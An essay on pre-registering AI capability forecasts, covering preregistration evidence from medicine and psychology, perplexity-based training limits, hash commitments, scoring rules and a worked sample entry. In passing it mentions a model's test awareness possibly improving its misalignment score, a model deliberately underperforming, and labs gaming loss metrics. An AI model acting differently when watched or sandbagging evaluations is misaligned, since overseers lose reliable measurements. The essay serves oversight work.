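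The best-known evidence that registration matters comes from medicine. In 2015, health researchers Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of heart treatments funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, after researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only two did. Earlier researchers could have measured several outcomes and emphasized whichever looked best. Other things also changed over this period, so registration may not explain the whole difference.

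A comparison in psychology points the same way. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) looked at 152 ordinary papers and 71 "registered reports", for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before anyone knows the result. Results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Some of this gap could be because researchers choose registered reports for riskier ideas. The format also stops journals from rejecting a study for a dull result, which a lab's private register would not do.

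Registration achieves much less when nobody compares the record with the publication. Ben Goldacre and colleagues checked 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found that only nine had reported their outcomes exactly as planned. The others left out planned outcomes or added new ones without saying so. AI labs would have the same temptation, because they can choose from hundreds of benchmarks and no journal editor checks their choice.

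Jake Hofman, Jessica Hullman and colleagues proposed a short registration form in 2023 for predictive modeling, where the main dangers include reusing test data and choosing a model or metric after seeing which does best. They tried the form with a small group of machine-learning researchers. A trial of that size can help improve the form, but it can't show that the form makes results more reliable.

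Experiments with AI agents leave even more choices open. If an agent completes a task 10% of the time, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts will succeed. The forecast "the agent will complete the task" is therefore almost meaningless unless the forecaster fixes the number of attempts, the budget, the tools and how much human help is allowed. Kirgis and colleagues fixed the time and money in advance, but one of their forecasts was still hard to score because nobody had defined "impressing" a reviewer.

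Evidence from other sciences shows that people report results differently when they have committed to a plan, though it doesn't prove that registration would make AI labs better forecasters. Since writing an entry would take very little work compared with the training run, this evidence is a good enough reason for labs to start registering predictions.

### Limits that depend on forecasts

Registered forecasts would matter more if labs agreed to limit how capable their models can be. Pachocki proposed using perplexity to set "common limits" that developers would not cross until they reached a milestone in understanding and monitoring AI that they had defined in advance, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models' written reasoning.

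机器之心 lists his reasons for choosing this measure. One number reflects a wide range of abilities, it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as benchmark scores, and it may give warning of abilities that nobody has tested. A lab can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

A lab that accepts such a limit needs a forecast before training. It could watch the loss and stop at the limit, but loss often falls faster near the end of a run, when the team reduces the size of each adjustment to the model. A record of past forecasts would help the lab choose a safety margin. If the limit were a loss of 0.70 and its forecasts had usually missed by up to 0.01, it could plan for 0.71 or 0.72.

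Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect what reinforcement learning adds, so a limit could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the more capable o3. Faisal (2026) quotes him in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A developer could also make its loss look worse without weakening its model.

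Kaplan also worries that a limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning on smaller models, which may be less safe. 机器之心 reports his evidence from four Claude models that went through later training together. On an automated test of misaligned behavior, where lower is better, the smallest model scored 3.19 and the largest 2.67. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the largest model also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could have improved its score. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and flaws in some of them contributed to recent incidents.

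Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: the model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These could accompany a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that labs wait some days before using a new frontier model to build stronger ones.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, still favor a perplexity limit, although they think other proposals would be better. They worry that labs would keep discovering better training methods without using them, and could then advance very quickly if the limit ended or somebody broke it. They also think later training may be able to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. Ivanov estimates that a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress,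 if the pattern in open models also holds for the leading labs.

### Keeping the forecast from competitors

A detailed forecast could help a rival by revealing how much computation a lab plans to use, which new method it trusts or how strong it expects its next model to be. Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's loss figures tells competitors more about the company's position, but thinks the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. Anthropic made the opposite choice when it redacted METR's assessment of its research.

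The lab could keep its predictions secret and still prove when it wrote them if it published a hash of the file. A hash function turns any file into a short string of characters. With a sound hash function, nobody has a practical way to recover the file from the string or to make a different file with the same string.

1. The lab writes its forecast in a file, adds a long random number and computes the hash.
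2. It publishes the hash before training begins, which shows that the file already exists.
3. After the scoring date it publishes the file, and anyone can recompute the hash to check that the lab hasn't changed a word.

The random number is necessary because forecasts can be easy to guess. If the file contained only a whole number from 0 to 100, a rival could compute all 101 hashes and see which one matched.

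A dishonest lab could publish hashes of 20 different forecasts and later reveal only the most accurate one. It could also refuse to reveal a forecast that turned out wrong. To prevent this, each training run should have one numbered entry and a date by which the lab has to reveal the forecast.

Unlike a hash, a trusted outside holder can read the entry before training and reject it if it is too vague. It can also publish a score without publishing the forecast. For example, it could report that the lab averaged 0.6 bits of surprisal over 40 questions, while a simple trend line averaged 0.9.

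Evaluators who work inside the labs could do this job. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several organizations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. 机器之心 reports that OpenAI has made a similar commitment. The evaluators would need the right to disclose that an entry is late, missing or changed, even if the lab can redact its contents.

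### Forecasts too vague to be wrong

Pachocki's forecast of "further transformative capabilities" is hard to score because it doesn't specify any. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's next sentence: "I don’t know what those capabilities will be".

A lab could also avoid being wrong by giving very wide ranges. Proper scoring rules discourage this. In a simple one for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time, the penalty is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it. If a model scores 62, the penalty is 10 for a forecast of 55 to 65, 40 for a forecast of 40 to 60, and 100 for a forecast of 0 to 100.

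Entries also have to specify the units. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total surprisal of 76 in natural-log units. If one splits the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.58. Measuring the loss per character of a fixed text would remove this difference.

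### Plans that change during training

Labs often change a training run after it has started, and sometimes before. According to 机器之心, Amodei announced at the end of November 2026 that Anthropic would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. That delay alone could make a forecast of Anthropic's best score by a fixed date too high. A forecast for the model itself, given its planned computation, would still be useful.

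When the plan changes, the lab can add a dated amendment that explains the change and lists any results it has already seen. The original forecast should stay in the record. Suppose a lab predicts a score of 60, watches the loss for a month, doubles the amount of training data and changes its prediction to 75. If the model scores 76, the amended forecast was accurate, but the lab had more information when making it. Scoring both forecasts shows how well the lab could predict before training and how much it learned during training.

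### Capabilities nobody lists

Labs can't register predictions about an ability that nobody has thought of. Accurate forecasts could make this problem worse if a lab concluded from them that other surprises were unlikely.

The lab could still estimate the probability that outside testers will find a serious ability missing from its list within 60 days of receiving the model. After several models, the evaluator could check whether the lists had been as complete as the lab expected.

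Outside evaluators could also write some of the tests after the lab has registered its plan, as in Chan's prediction evaluations. The lab's staff would then have to predict results on tasks they hadn't chosen. These methods would measure the blind spot and shrink it a little, but a lab would still need safeguards that work against abilities it didn't foresee.

### When a forecast becomes a target

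Staff who have predicted a score may want to reach it. They could keep improving a model's prompts until it scores the predicted 70 and then stop, even if another week of work would have raised the score to 80. The forecast would then look accurate although the lab had underestimated its model.

Kaplan describes the technical means of gaming in more detail. 机器之心 explains that a developer could change how it reduces the size of adjustments late in training, add a second training objective, or let the format of the test text drift away from that of the training text. Each of these changes could worsen the measured loss without weakening the model after reinforcement learning. They would cost the developer almost nothing, because customers don't pay for a good loss.

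Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example, a capable model that never outputs the letter "Z". Loss is average surprisal, so a model that assigns zero probability to a letter in the test text has infinite loss. They think auditors would notice anything so obvious, but it could be hard to decide whether an unusual training objective is a trick or a real improvement.

These methods would also work on a registered forecast of loss. However, a lab under a limit gains by making a strong model look weak, whereas a lab under a register that scores only accuracy gains by making the result match the forecast, whether the model must look weaker or stronger, and gains only reputation. If a model much stronger than forecast meant a delay, the lab would again have a reason to hide the model's strength. An outside evaluator should therefore run at least some of the tests.

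Kaplan considers a general capability index harder to game, because a developer would have to make its product worse or lie about its scores. This is convincing for a model on sale, but less so for one that only the lab uses, since nobody outside would notice if staff put little effort into testing it.

His objection that reinforcement learning can raise capability without changing the loss also applies to registration, since a register that recorded only loss would miss those gains. His other objection is weaker here, because registration doesn't limit pretraining and so gives labs little reason to switch to more reinforcement learning or to accumulate unused methods.

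### Training that comes after the forecast

In 2023, a forecast made before pretraining could cover most of GPT-4's exam performance. OpenAI found that the pretrained and finished models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Later models broke this pattern. For example, three Claude Sonnet models had nearly equal losses but very different scores on Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index.

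A lab could register its predictions in stages. It would make one forecast before pretraining, a second once it knows the pretraining loss but hasn't begun later training, and another before each major round of reinforcement learning. The second forecast would show whether an error in the first came from pretraining or from later training.

Anthropic's published figures, as 机器之心 reports them, allow a rough test of the second stage. A straight line fitted to the losses and index scores of Fable 5, Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 rises by about 6.5 points for each 0.01 that the loss falls. The line can then be used to estimate the scores of the three unreleased models from their losses:

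| Unreleased model | Loss | Score from the line | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 0.238 | 180 | 175.8 |
| September 2026 | 0.231 | 184 | 181.8 |
| November 2026 | 0.225 | 188 | 186.3 |

The line is too high each time, but only by about 2 to 4 points. This is encouraging, but the calculation was made afterwards and used four models, two of which came out after the first unreleased one. Later training also improved over the same months, so the line attributes some of the resulting gains to loss. The same method would have failed completely on the three Sonnets. Only forecasts registered before the scores existed could show which case is typical.

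How hard testers work to get good performance from a finished model also matters. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* summarizes a paper of the same name by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), who tested six forecasting methods on past results. They then made separate forecasts for agents with little optimization and for agents with carefully improved prompts and tools.

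"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that at the beginning of 2026, agents built with little effort to improve their performance would score 54% on the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and the best agents would score 87%. The best score at the end of 2025 was 80.9%, so the forecast for the best agents was about 6 points too high. That error is small compared with the 33 points between the two forecasts. A registered prediction that doesn't specify the level of effort could therefore seem right or wrong depending on how hard developers tried to raise the score.

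### A sample entry

A lab could begin with one sealed page for each large training run. This invented entry is for a model the lab plans to use internally before release. "Low effort" means one attempt per task with a standard prompt. "High effort" means two engineers spend three weeks improving the prompts and tools, with a budget of $50 per task.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Registration | 1 March, one week before pretraining, with an outside evaluator |
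| Model plan | 6 × 10²⁵ operations of pretraining, then up to 2 × 10²⁵ of later training |
| Pretraining loss | 80% range: 0.71 to 0.73 on a fixed set of unseen code |
| Software repairs, low effort | 80% range: 55 to 70 out of 100 |
| Software repairs, high effort | 80% range: 68 to 84; 98% range: 60 to 90 |
| Breaks into a simulated company network in ten attempts, high effort | 15% |
| Gives novices dangerous help with biology, by a defined test | 3% |
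| Outside testers find a serious ability missing from this list within 60 days | 20% |
| Scoring date | 30 days after later training ends, and before the model does AI research; day 60 for the missing-ability forecast |
| Large miss | A score above its 98% range, or an event given 5% or less |
| Response | Only testers may use the model for two weeks while they check for errors and repeat the test with new tasks; the lab revises its other forecasts |

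The lab bases its response on the 98% range because even a good forecaster's 80% range will miss one time in five. If the full entry had 12 independent scores, the chance of at least one landing above its 98% range by luck would be 11%. An unnecessary two-week delay for about one model in nine seems acceptable. A score below the range would need a different check, since training might have gone wrong or the model might be deliberately underperforming.

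Suppose the finished model scores 93 on software repairs at high effort. The 80% range was 16 points wide and the result was 9 points above it, so the penalty is 16 + 90 = 106. A trend line with a range of 62 to 90 would have received a penalty of 58. The score is also above the 98% range, so the lab restricts the model and the evaluator writes 60 new repair tasks of similar difficulty.

The model solves 48 of them, or 80%. That is inside the original range and well below 93, so the old tasks or their answers had most likely leaked into the training data. Similarly, while checking GPT-4, OpenAI found that parts of BIG-Bench had accidentally got into the model's training data, and left that benchmark out of its results. In the invented case, the large miss revealed a faulty test, and the lab's forecast of the model's ability was about right.

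The model also breaks into the simulated network. The lab had given this a 15% chance, so the result carries 2.7 bits of surprisal and doesn't count as a large miss. The lab still has to restrict the model's access to real networks immediately, because the danger depends on what the model can do and not on how surprised anyone is. It should have started preparing those restrictions in March, when it wrote down the 15% estimate.
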